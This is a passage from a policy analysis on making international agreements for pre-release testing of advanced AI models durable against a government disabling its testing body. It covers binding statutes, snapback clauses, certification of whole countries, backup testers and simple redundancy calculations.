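The last column matters most for AI testing. If Congress passed a law requiring companies to have their models tested, that duty would remain even if a president left the international agreement. The president might enforce it badly, but state officials, courts or a later president could still hold companies to it if the law gave them a role. British law has a comparable safeguard. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that ministers could not begin Britain's exit from the EU without an Act of Parliament, because leaving would take away rights that Parliament had put into domestic law.

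A statute takes longer to pass and may never pass, so governments increasingly use non-binding agreements instead. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) showed that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in American practice. The UK–US testing memorandum is non-binding. A more binding form would hinder only an executive that wanted to withdraw openly.

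### Suspending benefits automatically

The EU's data agreements with the United States continued despite damaged oversight because ending them required a decision that nobody in Brussels wanted to make. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal faced a similar problem. They wanted UN sanctions to return if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. Under their solution, called snapback, the Security Council would have to vote to keep the sanctions off rather than to restore them.

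Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, shortly before the power expired:

1. On 28 August they notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach. This started a 30-day clock.
2. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not get what they asked for.
3. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. It needed nine votes and got four.
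4. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin.
5. When the 30 days ended, at midnight GMT on the night of 27–28 September, the old UN sanctions applied again.

The mechanism worked as its designers intended, since no veto could preserve the sanctions relief, but it did much less for inspections. Iran had restricted inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, and it did not restore their access when the sanctions returned. In November it ended an interim arrangement with them. Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had any legal force.

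In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. It argued that it still could because the UN resolution endorsing the deal named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected this argument, and the attempt failed. An AI agreement with a snapback clause should therefore state who may trigger snapback and whether a government that has left the agreement keeps that right.

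For AI testing, the clause could name triggers that B can check from abroad. B would stop accepting A's test reports for new models if A's board had fewer than four members for 60 days, if A repealed the law that protects the board, or if the board failed to publish a summary within 30 days of a test. Loss of peer accreditation could be another trigger. Once a trigger was met, only a vote in B's parliament could keep the arrangement going. Specific triggers are better than a general loss of "independence", which B's ministers could debate for years.

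An automatic clause can have a large effect on A. In the earlier illustration, the founding government's net gain from cheating was 7 and future cooperation was worth 8, assuming B was certain to respond. If A's president thinks there is only a 50% chance of a response, the expected loss of cooperation falls to 4, which is less than 7, so he cheats. If an automatic clause raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 7.2, which is slightly more than 7, so he keeps the promise.

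Suspension could also hurt B, because its hospitals could lose access to useful models over a dispute that doesn't involve them. Limiting the suspension to new models would reduce the harm. A president could also undermine oversight while meeting every condition in the clause, by filling all five seats with loyal friends and having them publish a bland summary every month. B would need at least one condition that is hard to fake, such as being allowed to repeat a random sample of A's tests.

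Under Belfield's proposal, only countries with certified rules for advanced AI could import the best chips, so access to those chips is another benefit that could be suspended. The threat of suspension could work well against a government that buys its chips abroad, but it would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

### Certifying whole countries

Under an automatic clause between two countries, B still bears the consequences alone. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed spreading that burden across the members of a new International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking whether each had adopted common standards and could reliably enforce them. Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse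 to sell those countries chips.

The model comes from aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits national regulators and leaves enforcement to other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also checks foreign regulators itself. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico because the Mexican regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law, an effect few human rights bodies have had on a government, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

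Certification would catch methods that narrower designs miss, because auditors would check whether the regulator does its job, however the executive had weakened it. A country could lose its certificate if its executive fired the board, halved its budget or ordered it to be lenient with one company. Trager and colleagues would also let countries write the import ban into their own laws as a condition of membership. B's ministers would then have to change the law to keep buying from A, so doing nothing would punish A instead of protecting it.

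The proposal needs far more agreement than exists now. Governments would have to settle common standards, create the organisation and accept its verdicts on their own compliance. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow and the stronger version of the regime could collapse. If the president of the United States, which is one of those markets, refused an audit, members would have to choose between enforcing the rules and keeping access to most of the world's leading models, and they might well choose access. The design therefore seems better suited to holding middle-sized countries to the rules than to restraining an American executive.

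### Keeping a second tester

B could also prepare in case A's institute stops working. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified it, grounded it on 13 March. European engineers then did their own review and cleared the aircraft about ten weeks after the Americans did. Europe had relied on the FAA for years, but it had kept enough expertise to judge the aircraft itself.

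Agreements on testing often discourage this kind of spare capacity. According to Trager and colleagues, the international system for certifying electrical equipment bars countries from repeating one another's tests, which keeps them from slowing or politicizing the process. That rule makes sense while every tester is reliable. But under it, B would gradually lose the engineers who could take over the testing, and it could not rehire them in a month.

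Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious second tester for American models. An American president cannot dismiss its director or cut its budget, but he might stop American companies from giving foreigners access to unreleased models, perhaps through export controls. The institute could then test the models only after their release.

State law adds another layer of oversight in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But it does not require an independent test before release. The December 2025 order that gave the FTC its AI assignment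 also set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws.

A foreign government can work directly with a U.S. state. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the arrangement intruded on federal control of foreign affairs, but lost in federal district court in 2020. B could probably make a similar agreement with California to exchange incident reports, though the precedent comes from one trial court.

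Private lawsuits depend least on any government, because no official has to approve them. A law could let a rival developer sue a company that released an untested model, though rivals may also sue to slow a competitor whose model is safe. Members of the public would have more trouble showing they were entitled to sue.

### How much a second body helps

A simple calculation shows the value of a second body and its main weakness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a testing body has a 15% chance each year of an executive disabling it, and that nobody repairs it afterwards. Its chance of lasting eight years, or two American presidential terms, is 0.85 multiplied by itself eight times:

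0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27

Now add a second body with the same risk, and suppose that either one can do the job alone. If their risks are unrelated, oversight ends only when both bodies fail. Each fails within eight years with probability 0.73, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47

The improvement is large, but it depends on the risks being unrelated. If both offices are in the same department, a president could close them on the same day. In the next table, each body's yearly risk stays at 15%, but the share that comes from events disabling both at once varies.

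| Yearly chance of an event that disables both bodies | Chance that at least one lasts eight years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 15% | 0.27 |

The second body adds nothing in the last row. A British institute paired with an American one would be nearer the top of the table, but below the first row, because an American order blocking foreign access would weaken the British institute too. The president cannot dismiss a Californian office, but a hostile Congress could still act against it.

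How quickly a disabled body can be restored matters at least as much as how long it survives. If restoration took two years on average, a single body would be working about 77% of the time, and at least one of two unrelated bodies would be working about 95% of the time. B may therefore gain more from a tester that can rebuild quickly, with its records and test questions stored safely abroad, than from one with slightly better legal protection.

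### A combination for frontier testing

For a promise to test the most advanced models before release, the best design probably combines three measures. A's legislature would forbid companies to release such a model without a test report, so a company still could not release one if A's executive disabled the tester. Institutes in both A and B would have a legal right to test the model before release. B would automatically stop accepting A's reports on new models if a named safeguard disappeared, unless B's parliament voted to continue.

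Each part covers a weakness in another. If a president removes the staff of A's institute, B's testers are still in place. Blocking their access would be a public act that can trigger the lapse. If B's parliament waives the lapse, A's law still bans untested releases, and states or rival companies could enforce the ban if the law allowed them to. The body's legal home and the treaty's exact form matter less in this arrangement, though adding a legislative auditor would cost little.

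Congress shows little sign of passing such a law, though a self-binding rule could support the American side in the meantime. B can achieve part of the same result alone by passing a law that requires its own institute to test advanced models before they are sold in B. No American president can repeal that law. But B would have leverage only over companies that want its customers, and none over models that a company keeps for its own use. Developers might choose to stay out of a small country's market, so a small country would do better to share an institute and a testing rule with its neighbours.

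Several developments would change this choice. If the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for a body that only investigates, Congress could make that body the main American tester, and B would need less capacity of its own. An order forbidding companies to show unreleased models to foreigners would instead be a reason to rely more on state offices and private testers inside the United States. The lapse clause would lose its value if partners waived it the first few times it applied. If British and American institutes tested the same models for years and kept reaching the same results, even as presidents and directors changed, B could reasonably choose a cheaper arrangement.
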